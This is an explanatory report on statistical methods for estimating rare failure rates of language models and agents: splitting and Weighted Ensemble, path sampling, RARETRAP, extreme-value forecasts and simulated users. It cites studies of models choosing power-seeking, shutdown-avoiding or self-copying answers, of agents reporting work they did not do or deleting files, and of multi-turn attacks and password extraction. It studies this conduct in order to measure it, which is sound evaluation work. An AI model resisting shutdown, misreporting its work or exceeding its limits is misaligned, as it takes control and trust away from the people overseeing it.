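Suppose that a tenth of the trajectories at level 1 are certain to reach level 2 and the rest never will. About ten of the 100 survivors, give or take three, would be certain to reach level 2. The estimated fraction reaching level 2 would then have a relative error of about 30%, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 independent trajectories. Making more copies of the same 100 survivors would not reduce this error.

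Family lines also die out by chance. Even if all copies have equal prospects, the 100 trajectories that reach level 6 in the example descend from only about 29 of the original 1,000. An error bar computed from the number of trajectories in one run will therefore usually be too narrow, so an evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times and measure how much the estimates differ.

### Weighted Ensemble, step by step

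Liu and colleagues took Weighted Ensemble, a splitting method chemists use to simulate molecules, and applied it to text. The method keeps a fixed number N of partly written responses, each with a weight that starts at 1/N.

1. Extend: the original model continues every partial response to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. Bin: the evaluator groups the partial responses by progress score.
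3. Resample: each bin gets a set number of places, and the evaluator fills them by drawing from the bin's members in proportion to their weights. A bin with few members gains copies, and a crowded one loses members.
4. Carry the weights: everything now in a bin gets an equal share of the bin's total weight.
5. After the last checkpoint, a judge labels the complete responses. The estimate is the total weight of the failures.

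For example, suppose 1,000 partial responses start with a weight of 0.001 each. At the first checkpoint, 990 look ordinary and 10 look suspicious. The evaluator keeps 500 of the ordinary responses and copies the suspicious ones until there are 500 of them too. Each bin keeps its total weight, so the ordinary responses now weigh 0.99 ÷ 500 = 0.00198 each and the suspicious ones 0.01 ÷ 500 = 0.00002 each. If 50 of the suspicious responses and none of the others turn out harmful, the estimated rate of harmful responses is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Without copying, the ten suspicious responses would have produced one harmful response on average, and often none.

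The progress score can't bias this estimate. A partial response of weight w, in a bin with total weight W and n places, gets n × w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight after resampling is still w. The original model then continues each copy. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the bins are formed, as long as each occupied bin keeps at least one place.

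A poor score still wastes samples. If the suspicious label in the example were random, half the places would go to ten arbitrary responses, leaving 500 to represent the other 990. The evaluator would need about twice as many samples as with plain sampling, and the loss would grow with each checkpoint where this happened.

In the variance formula that Liu and colleagues derive, each bin at a checkpoint contributes

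(π² ÷ α) × (U + V),

where π is the bin's share of the probability and α its share of the places. V measures how much the bin's members differ in their chance of eventual failure, and U measures how much those chances will still change before the next checkpoint. A good score puts responses with similar prospects together, which makes V small.

### How much did it save?

In the main test, a 33-million-parameter model wrote children's stories, and a toxic story counted as a failure. Each of the 40 runs had 14,336 samples. The estimate of the true failure probability, from about a million plain samples, was 1.24 in 100,000.

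| Progress score | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Spread between runs, per 100,000 | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's internal activations, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 times |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 times |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 times |

The best score roughly halved the number of samples needed. Using the toxicity score from the start was worse than plain sampling, because the opening words of a story seldom show whether it will turn toxic. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped early text by the model's activations and switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint.

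These efficiency gains are small compared with what the theory allows. If the path to a toxic story could be divided into about five equally likely steps that the score could detect, and the rounds were independent, splitting would have been about 1,800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Even with the best score, the spread of estimates between runs was larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. But only 2.9% of these runs gave an estimate of zero, whereas about 84% of plain samples of the same size would contain no failures.

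Liu and colleagues also report that Weighted Ensemble came closer to the true value than two methods that alter the model. Its average estimate was off by 1% to 4% with activation-based scores, compared with 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues and 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). But chance could explain these differences. The estimates vary so widely that even the best average over 40 runs is uncertain by about 25%. The reference used for the true value is also uncertain by 28%, because the million plain samples behind it contained only about 13 failures.

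The researchers then tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples in each of five runs. Failures were much more common, at 0.25% to 3.8% in the three categories they highlight, and the average estimates were within 14% to 26% of the reference. For the two more common categories, estimates from plain sampling with 1,024 responses would have varied about as much or less. The results suggest a saving over plain sampling only for the rarest category, illegal goods, and five runs are too few to measure it.

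Splitting has a more convincing advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, so that about seven times as many stories counted as failures. Weighted Ensemble, with its most accurate score, estimated the new rate to within about 1%. The two methods that alter the model, whose samples concentrated on the original kind of failure, gave estimates about 60% too low. An evaluator who expects to revise the judge could use splitting and relabel the samples later without running the model again.

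### Other things to split on

Three more studies use splitting or a closely related method. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the endings of complete responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt, using a method called RARETRAP. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) works with the model's internal activations.

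| Method | What it copies or changes | Access it needs | Models tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted Ensemble | Partial responses | Continuing partial text; activations for the best scores | Story model with 33 million parameters; chat models with 7 and 8 billion |
| Path sampling | Endings of complete responses | Continuing partial text | Story model with 8 million parameters |
| RARETRAP | Prompts | Replies only | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
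| Adaptive splitting on activations | Activations behind a single output token | Full internal access | Models with one, two and four layers |

Dorman and colleagues use path sampling, which cuts a response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher, and otherwise replaces it with probability e^(−λ × drop in score), where λ sets how strongly the search favors high scores. The researchers run this with several values of λ and combine the results to recover the original probabilities.

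Path sampling has been used to look for children's stories that were unusually hard to read, in 100-token responses. With the same number of generated tokens, it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could measure. However, doubling the number of steps changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full size, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The method also took about eight million rewrites. If each rewrite took 150 turns, half of a 300-turn session, that many would take 1.2 billion turns, 40 times as many as plain sampling of long sessions in the running example.

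RARETRAP works on commercial models. It turns 200 random numbers into a prompt of about 40 tokens, sends the prompt to the model and scores the reply. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind the highest-scoring replies and keeps the changed versions whose replies score above the current level. The score was either the reply's length or its repetitiveness. Eshra and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would generate at least 20,000 tokens for about 3 in 10,000 of these prompts. The estimate took 3,700 queries, while plain sampling with the same number of queries would produce about one such reply on average.

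Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against plain sampling in four settings, and the averages agreed. But they acknowledge that the rates don't describe real use. The prompts come from a second model's token representations, and choosing a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behavior was so common that splitting was unnecessary.

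Parulekar and Liu tested their method on Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often a rare token ranks first. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the best earlier activation-based method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on two-layer models. When underestimates counted for much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Both methods produce sets of activations that don't correspond to any actual text, so neither gives an evaluator a prefix to continue a session from.

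*SCARCE* comes closest to long conversations. It uses 20-turn dialogues in which an attacking model repeatedly tries to get a harmful answer out of Llama-3.1-8B. The progress score comes from the judge's activations, and splitting estimates how often replies score above a threshold. The estimated rates per turn were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

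This doesn't show that splitting can find a rare path through a dialogue, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The final rates were small because the researchers assumed that few users were attackers, as few as 1 in 1,000 in the main test. The progress score also helps define what counts as a failure, so a poor score biases the result, which doesn't happen in Weighted Ensemble. The researchers correct for this bias with labeled examples. When they applied the correction for one style of attack to another, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the correction reduced the error to 2.9%.

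*SCARCE* also guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This limits overestimates, but a developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper limit on the true rate, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

### What makes a good progress score?

The best possible progress score is the prefix's actual chance of ending in failure. That chance is unknown, but a model can learn to predict it. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend a set of partial samples, weight them and resample, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats adaptive splitting as one of these methods. In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the learned prediction is called a twist function. It also changes which token the model is likely to write next, so the weights have to correct for that, as in importance sampling.

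Weighted Ensemble shares four of its five authors with Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, a related method published two months earlier. Weighted Ensemble groups that method with those that learn a proposal distribution for one fixed prompt. The earlier method would therefore face the same risk of weight collapse if applied to whole sessions.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single response would give the exact chance of failure if the method had a perfectly accurate score. The method scores every prefix and uses the model's next-token probabilities to calculate the average change in score at the next step. The estimate for a response is the starting score plus the sum of these average changes. If the score is the true chance of failure, every average change is zero, because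 the current chance already accounts for everything that might come next. The estimate then equals the starting score, which is the true chance of failure.

Learned scores have helped much less. When Re and colleagues applied them to rare-event estimates made with Dorman and colleagues' path-sampling approach, the variance fell by a median of 12%. This still had the same effect as collecting about 900,000 more responses, because the original estimates used so many.

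An evaluator can check whether a useful score is possible before building one. *LatticeSMC* (2026), a paper on generating music and dance in chunks, continues each prefix several times and compares the outcomes. A score could predict how outcomes differ between prefixes, but not the noise among continuations of the same prefix.

For rare failures, this check needs a substitute outcome. If 1 in 1,000 long sessions fails, continuing 100 prefixes 16 times each would produce one or two failures, too few to compare anything. The evaluator could instead use a milder, more common failure and hope that the serious one develops in the same way.

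### Branching a whole session

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) applies splitting to wireless networks that degrade in stages, much as a session can go wrong gradually. An evaluator could adapt Weighted Ensemble to sessions as follows.

1. Draw first messages from long sessions in the logs and start N sessions, each with a simulated user and a weight of 1/N.
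2. At chosen turns, such as every fiftieth, save everything needed to continue: the text in the model's context, the simulated user's instructions and, for an agent, the state of its tools.
3. Score each prefix by signs of trouble. The model may have agreed to something it first refused, drifted from its original instructions, or reported work it didn't do.
4. Copy and drop sessions within each group of scores, adjust the weights, and continue every copy with new random choices.
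5. When a session fails, set it aside with its weight. At the end, add up the weights of all the failed sessions.

Branching between turns is in one respect easier than branching partway through a reply, which some services don't let outsiders do. The evaluator only has to send the conversation so far. The simulated user also responds only to replies that the original model writes, although the result still depends on how realistic that user is.

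In the running example, 1 in 1,000 long sessions fails, and measuring that rate to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 30 million turns. Suppose that one in ten of these sessions contains a small concession by turn 100, one in ten of those contains a larger one by turn 200, and one in ten of those fails by turn 300. Under ideal independence, splitting would reach the same accuracy by running 2,700 sessions through each 100-turn stage. That takes 810,000 turns, about 1/37 as many.

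Splitting could also collect dangerous prefixes for the method that estimates each turn's hazard from a single altered reply.

### Failures without warning signs

The 37-fold saving depends on every failure following two visible concessions. Real failures may give no warning, or the evaluator may be looking for the wrong signs.

Suppose instead there is one checkpoint at turn 150, where 1% of long sessions show a warning sign. Within each group, with the sign or without it, all sessions have the same chance of failing later. The table shows how many long sessions are needed for a 10% error, depending on how many failures follow a warning and how the evaluator divides the continuations. Plain sampling needs about 100,000.

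| Failures preceded by the sign | Half of the continuations go to flagged sessions | A tenth go to flagged sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 12,000 | 19,000 |
| 90% | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Half | 102,000 | 62,000 |
| None | 198,000 | 110,000 |

Dividing the continuations equally between flagged and unflagged sessions reduces the computation needed by a factor of more than eight if the sign precedes every failure, but the reduction disappears if the sign precedes only half of them. Giving flagged sessions a tenth of the continuations is safer, because a useless sign then increases the computation needed by only about 10%. This is probably the better starting point for an evaluator who doesn't know how failures develop.

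The estimate is unbiased in every row, but a small test can still be misleading. If half of the failures come without warning, those failures carry large weights, and a small test may contain none of them. Most such tests would then give an estimate of about half the true rate.

A warning sign also has to be uncommon. In the earlier example of a chatbot that makes a small false claim in 2% of turns and may later try to cover it up, about 95% of sessions would contain a false claim by turn 150. Copying those sessions would hardly change the sample, even though no cover-up can happen without a false claim.

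### When the judge only says yes or no

A judge that only labels whole sessions as failures or not gives splitting no basis for choosing which sessions to copy, since every unfinished session has the same label. Dorman and colleagues make the same point about properties that are almost always zero, and recommend using a smoother substitute that correlates with the property of interest.

The judge could instead score each turn from 1 to 10, as in the SIM-VAIL tests of simulated vulnerable users. But whole-number scores cause ties, which Eshra and colleagues acknowledge can bias their method. Suppose an evaluator sets a level meant to pass the top 10% of sessions, but 30% share the top score and all pass. Recording the pass rate as 10% instead of 30% makes the estimate three times too low, and three such steps make it 27 times too low. Using the fraction that actually passed fixes this particular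 error. Weighted Ensemble avoids it because each bin keeps its actual weight.

Researchers could also train a score on examples of failure, but they would first need the examples. For outsiders who can't read a model's activations, Liu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, grouping prefixes by their representations in a separate text-embedding model.

### Tools that can't be copied

An agent's session includes files, databases, running programs and sometimes other people. An evaluator can copy the files and programs if the agent works in an isolated environment. Emails the agent has sent or orders it has placed on a live website are harder to handle, because the evaluator can't return the outside world to its state at turn 150 and continue from there in ten different ways.

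An incomplete copy of a session's state can bias the estimate. If a saved session loses a background program that would later have reported an error, its copies may run more smoothly than the original would have. If copies share a database, a deletion in one could also cause a failure in another. The proof that Weighted Ensemble is unbiased assumes that each copy continues exactly as the original process would, which is not true in either case. A simulated tool avoids the copying problem but again raises the question of how realistic the simulation is.

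### When to branch, and what it costs

Branching late saves turns, but copies made at turn 290 have only ten turns to diverge. Branching at turn 50 gives them more time, but the first 50 turns may contain no sign of what will happen. Climate modelers have a similar problem with sudden extremes such as heavy rain. One solution is to branch a simulation some time before the peak so that the copies have time to diverge. In one set of climate simulations, this made estimates of rare extremes about five to ten times faster.

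An evaluator could find a good time to branch a session by making a few copies of it at each of several turns and measuring how quickly the copies' scores diverge. If copies stay alike for 100 turns, checkpoints every ten turns would mostly produce near-duplicates.

The model also processes a longer history at each later turn. If every turn is equally long and the model reprocesses the full history each time, it processes about three times as much text in turns 151 to 300 as in the first 150. Copies share their history up to the branch, so a server that stores its earlier computation can reuse some of it. An outside evaluator may still have to pay for the full history again with each copy.

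An evaluator can repeat the procedure to measure its error without using more compute, by dividing one budget among several smaller runs. But if each run has 1,000 sessions and the warning sign appears in 1% of them, all the flagged copies in a run will descend from about ten sessions.

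## Can extreme-value statistics reach beyond what was tested?

Splitting still needs some failures to produce an estimate, but extreme-value statistics can work from near misses alone. The evaluator scores how close each session came to failing, fits a curve to the highest scores, and extends the curve to levels that no session reached. Engineers use much the same method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

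Researchers have tested such forecasts on single replies from language models. Applying them to sessions is an extension.

### Two theorems about extremes

The first theorem is about the highest of n independent scores from one distribution. As n grows, the maximum usually rises, so statisticians shift and rescale it. If the rescaled maximum z then settles into any fixed distribution, it has to be one of this form:

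P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)).

When the shape parameter ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−z)), which is the Gumbel distribution.

The second theorem covers every score above a high threshold u, so it makes use of more data. Under the same conditions, the amount by which a score S exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(S > u + y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

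Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by the same amount, about 2.3σ. When ξ is positive, each tenfold increase raises the score by more than the last. When ξ is negative, the increases shrink, and no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

Multiplying the fitted curve by the share of all scores above u gives the full tail. *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (2025) does this, using the observed data below the threshold and the fitted curve above it. If 5% of sessions score above u, with σ = 1 and ξ = 0, about 1 in 3,000 sessions will score above u + 5.

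### Choosing the threshold

The theorem holds only in the limit of a very high threshold. A lower threshold gives the evaluator more scores to fit, but the formula may not describe them well. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) handles this trade-off by choosing the threshold automatically with a series of goodness-of-fit tests.

An estimate of ξ can be unreliable even when the fit is good. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used a toxicity classifier to score text from four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. The fit passed its test in every condition. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

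The pilot used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 per condition. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold, so with 100 scores it is at least 0.1 unless ξ is negative. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models requires about 1,570 such scores from each model, or about 31,000 prompts per model.

The choice of threshold can also produce a false result in a large sample. Two of the models seemed to have different tails when Zhou set the threshold at the 97th percentile, but not at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th. Zhou therefore recommends reporting ξ over a range of thresholds. In this study, Zhou accepted an estimate only if it changed by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved two percentile points either way.

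### Probabilities can't exceed one

A curve with a positive or zero ξ will eventually predict values above 100% if it is fitted directly to probabilities. The 100% limit can also distort the fit. Zhou's classifier gave scores between 0 and 1, and many very toxic texts scored just below 1. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, the estimated ξ was 1.21 with the threshold at the 95th percentile and −1.01 at the 99th.

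Zhou fixed this with the logit transformation, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scores near 0 and 1 over an unlimited range. At the 99th percentile, the estimates for the four models then fell between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed. But a transformation can't fix every score. Zhou also tried a measure of how improbable the text was under another model. This measure has no upper limit, and the generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit it at any threshold tested.

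Jones and colleagues transform an elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of 0.01% becomes −2.2, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. Converting back from ψ always gives a probability between 0 and 1, however far the evaluator extends the curve.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The method of Jones and colleagues has five steps.

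1. Draw m queries at random and estimate each one's elicitation probability.
2. Convert the probabilities to scores ψ and rank them.
3. Assign the i-th highest score a rarity of i/(m + 1). The highest of 999 scores, for example, is taken to be a 1-in-1,000 score.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log S = aψ + b, where S is the rarity.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability.

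The straight line is the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0 and σ = −1/a. Jones and colleagues argue for this shape by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls during training, but they don't derive it.

Suppose an evaluator takes one prefix from each of 999 long sessions and estimates the chance that the next reply will be a failure. The ten highest estimates are 2%, 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.2%, 0.12%, 0.09%, 0.06%, 0.05% and 0.04%.

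The highest becomes ψ = −1.364 with log S = log(1/1,000) = −6.908, and the tenth becomes ψ = −2.057 with log S = log(10/1,000) = −4.605. Least squares on all ten points gives a = −3.275 and b = −11.347. For 100,000 prefixes, log n is 11.513, so

ψ = (11.513 − 11.347)/3.275 = 0.051, and p = exp(−exp(−0.051)) = 0.39.

The most dangerous of 100,000 prefixes is forecast to lead to a failure 39% of the time, although no prefix in the sample did so more than 2% of the time. The same line implies that about 1 prefix in 280,000 leads to a failure more than half the time.

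Fitting only the five highest scores would give 36%, and halving the highest probability to 1% would give 29%. The assumed shape matters much more. This table varies only the shape parameter, ξ, with the same scale and the curve still starting at the 1-in-100 score.

| Shape ξ | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 prefixes |
| --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 4% |
| −0.1 | 18% |
| 0 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 99% |

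With ten scores, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.3, which is too large to tell these rows apart. The forecast looks precise only because the method fixes ξ at zero.

### From the worst prefix to a rate

Evaluators usually want to know how often replies fail overall, which is the average elicitation probability across all prefixes. The ten prefixes above contribute 4.1 failures per 100,000 replies to the sample average, and the worst one accounts for 2.0 of that.

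To forecast aggregate risk (the chance of at least one failure in n queries), Jones and colleagues use the fitted line for the top 1/m of the distribution and the observed probabilities for the rest. In the example, prefixes rarer than 1 in 1,000 contribute 7.0 failures per 100,000 replies according to the line. This replaces the 2.0 contributed by the worst observed prefix, so the total rises from 4.1 to 9.1. The other 989 prefixes add the same small amount to both totals. More than half of the estimated rate would then come from kinds of prefix that the evaluator has probably never seen.

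Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. If a prefix has an elicitation probability of 0.04%, 25,000 replies will contain about ten failures, enough to measure the probability to within about 30%. Sampling 25,000 replies for each of the 999 prefixes would take about 25 million replies, almost as many as the 30 million turns that plain sampling of long sessions needs in the running example. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries unlikely to reach the top ten, or using importance sampling. In most of their experiments, they avoided sampling by calculating the model's probability of writing one specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it.

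### Tests on up to 500,000 queries

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behavior. The first was giving instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The second was choosing the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For these questions, they used about 100,000 system prompts that assigned the model different jobs and personalities.

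The forecasts were made from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. Most were for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and those for aggregate risk went up to 500,000. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table converts the average errors on a logarithmic scale into multiplicative factors.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve through all scores |
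| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst query, dangerous instructions | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability, dangerous instructions | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous instructions | 20-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

These comparisons show that the highest scores contain information that the average scores don't. But a 50-fold error is large if a release decision depends on the number. Some very bad misses contributed to that error, since 72% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%.

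The forecasts for the multiple-choice questions look much better, with an average error of 5 percentage points in the worst-case probability, compared with 12 for the baseline. Some of these cases were easy because the sample already included a system prompt that made the model choose the misaligned answer more than half the time. In the other cases, where a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

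Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to real failures. They sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the replies contained key information. Their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the sample but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. These forecasts extrapolated less far, to at most 10,000 queries.

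Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries were sampled, and that the sample may be too small to show the true tail. Their forecasts have no error bars. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, but adversaries who adapt to the model won't.

### Too high on average, too low when it mattered

Only 34% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous instructions were too low, so the method tends to overestimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that part of the overestimation comes from the fitting procedure. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, assigning a rarity of i/(m + 1) makes the fitted line too steep on average. When n is 100 times m, the average forecast for n queries is as high as the expected maximum of 4.6n queries. Schwarzer and Niekum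 derive corrections that remove this bias.

Treating the bias as a safety margin would be risky. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

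Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on what the evaluator measures. In a separate analysis of WildChat with samples of 5,000, forecasts were too low for one score and too high for others. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores level off near a ceiling that the sample hadn't reached, while the fitted line keeps rising.

### A forecast without a curve

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast. They reused their estimates for 7,725 queries that rephrased harmful requests, with 25 versions of each request. They randomly assigned 30% of the queries to an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst case in the other 70%.

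If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1 query in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, the chance of at least one such query among 500 new ones is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. Angell and colleagues took F directly from the evaluation set, without fitting an extreme-value distribution. Their predictions closely matched the results at different values of τ.

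This was a fairly easy test because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. If individual paraphrases were split at random, nearly every request in the larger set would also have had a differently worded version in the smaller one. The method also can't predict anything worse than the worst query observed, because F(τ) equals 1 above that point and the formula gives zero. It is useful when the evaluation set already contains dangerous queries and you want to know how often more will turn up.

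### More sessions are not longer sessions

The theorems apply only to more draws from the same distribution. An evaluator who has tested 1,000 sessions of up to 50 turns can use them to forecast the worst of a million sessions with the same mix of lengths. They don't support a forecast about turn 300, because none of the tested sessions ran that long.

The two invented models compared earlier, one with a constant hazard and one with a rising hazard, fail equally often in 19-turn sessions. A forecast of 190 failures in a million more sessions of that length would be right for either model. But at 500 turns, the model with the rising hazard fails more than 20 times as often as the other, and counting failures in 19-turn sessions would not reveal this difference.

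An evaluator could let the fitted curve depend on session length by testing several lengths, estimating the tail for each, and assuming that the trend continues. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 prefix has an elicitation probability of 0.24% at turn 30 and 0.71% at turn 90. If ψ rises linearly with the logarithm of the turn number, the probability at turn 270 will be 1.7%. If ψ rises linearly with the turn number itself, the probability will be 6.5%. Both lines fit the two measured points exactly, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either. The trend could also break at a particular length, for instance where an agent starts to summarize its earlier messages.

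No study has tested such a forecast across session lengths, but Schwarzer and Niekum tested one across a comparable change of population. They gave a model a secret password and tried to extract it with several families of prompts. When they fitted the forecast only to the mildest family and applied it to the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

The safest approach is to sample sessions as long as the ones in the forecast, even if the sample has only a few hundred. The forecast then extrapolates only to more sessions, not to longer ones.

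### When high scores come in clusters

The basic forms of both theorems assume that scores are independent, but in a session that is going badly, several turns in a row may score high.

For many kinds of dependence, statisticians can correct the first theorem with a single number, the extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1. If F(x) is the share of turns that score at most x, then

P(maximum of n turns ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ).

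The highest score among the n dependent turns behaves roughly like the highest among nθ independent ones. Clusters of high scores contain about 1/θ scores on average. To estimate θ, the evaluator chooses a high threshold, groups scores above it into one cluster if only a few lower-scoring turns separate them, and divides the number of clusters by the number of scores above the threshold.

Suppose 20 turns score above the threshold and fall into five clusters, so θ is 0.25. If each turn has a 1-in-a-million chance of reaching a dangerous level, the chance that at least one of a million turns does so is 63% if turns are independent and 22% if θ is 0.25. The expected number of dangerous turns is one in both cases, but with clustering they tend to occur in groups of about four. If each failing session contains one cluster, 1/θ is also the average number of failing turns per failing session, which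 is needed to convert a per-turn rate into a per-session rate.

The extremal index works when turns far apart in a session are nearly independent and scores have the same distribution at every turn. Long sessions may violate both conditions, since the hazard can change with the turn number and one early mistake may affect everything that follows. A simpler method is to keep only the highest score from each session and fit the curve to those scores. Each session then counts once, however its turns depend on one another, and the forecast is per session.

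One person's sessions are still dependent. Someone who returns every day with the same delusion or the same badly configured coding project may produce high scores each time, and this dependence doesn't fade. If 200 high-scoring sessions come from ten people, the standard error of ξ could be closer to 0.3, as for ten independent scores, than to 0.07, as for 200. Keeping only each user's highest score solves this problem too, but the forecast is then per user instead of per session. To get an error bar for a per-session forecast, the evaluator could instead resample users, keeping all of each user's sessions together.

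### A cause that the sample missed

Even with independent sessions of the right length, the highest scores may all come from one cause of failure while the worst failures come from another.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prefixes from long agent sessions, and the highest elicitation probability is one in a million. The top scores lie on a straight line, and extending it gives a worst case of about 1 in 6,000 among 100,000 prefixes. But in 1 prefix in 10,000, the agent's software has dropped the instruction not to delete files, and the next reply deletes something important half the time. The evaluator's sample has a 90% chance of containing no such prefix. In real use, 100,000 prefixes would include about ten of them and lead to about five deletions.

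The fit would pass every test because it correctly describes the prefixes the evaluator sampled. Raising the threshold or checking its stability wouldn't help either.

Schwarzer and Niekum built this problem into their password experiment. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 would miss them about 87% of the time, while the larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. They also prove that two populations can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have extremes that are arbitrarily far apart. A forecast of the worst case can therefore be badly wrong even when the test set closely matches real use on average.

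If the evaluator knows about a rare condition, such as a dropped instruction, they can sample it on purpose, fit its tail separately and weight the result by how often the condition occurs. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They fine-tuned it to make forecasts from small samples more accurate. This reduced the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60 and also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But the training data included the optimized attacks, so the result doesn't show that such training would help with undiscovered causes of failure.

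## How far do simulated users distort the estimate?

Replay stops after one new reply because the next user message in the log responds to the original reply. Continuing the session requires a new user message. People could write these messages, but at one minute per turn, they would need 500,000 hours for the 100,000 long sessions in the running example. Most evaluators therefore use a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation.

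A failure rate measured with simulated users is sure to match the rate in real use only if the simulator, after any conversation history, writes each possible message as often as real people would. No simulator comes close to that, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

| How simulated users differ from people | Likely effect on the measured failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| More polite, clearer and more forthcoming | Too low |
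| Less varied | Usually too low for rare failures |
| Instructed to probe for weaknesses | Too high |
| Leave too early or too late | Either |
| Small errors that build up over many turns | Either, and larger in long sessions |
| Recognizable as part of a test | Probably too low |

### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison between simulated users and people. It used τ-bench, which tests an agent on airline and retail customer service. The researchers had 451 people role-play the customers in the same 165 tasks, three times each, and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent in the main comparison.

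The simulated customers were much easier to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator would often give a name, email address and order number at once. When things went badly, people accused the agent more often, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

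The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An evaluator using the easiest simulator would report a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, missing about four failures in ten. With both people and simulators, a task counted as complete if the database ended up in the expected state, which is a crude test.

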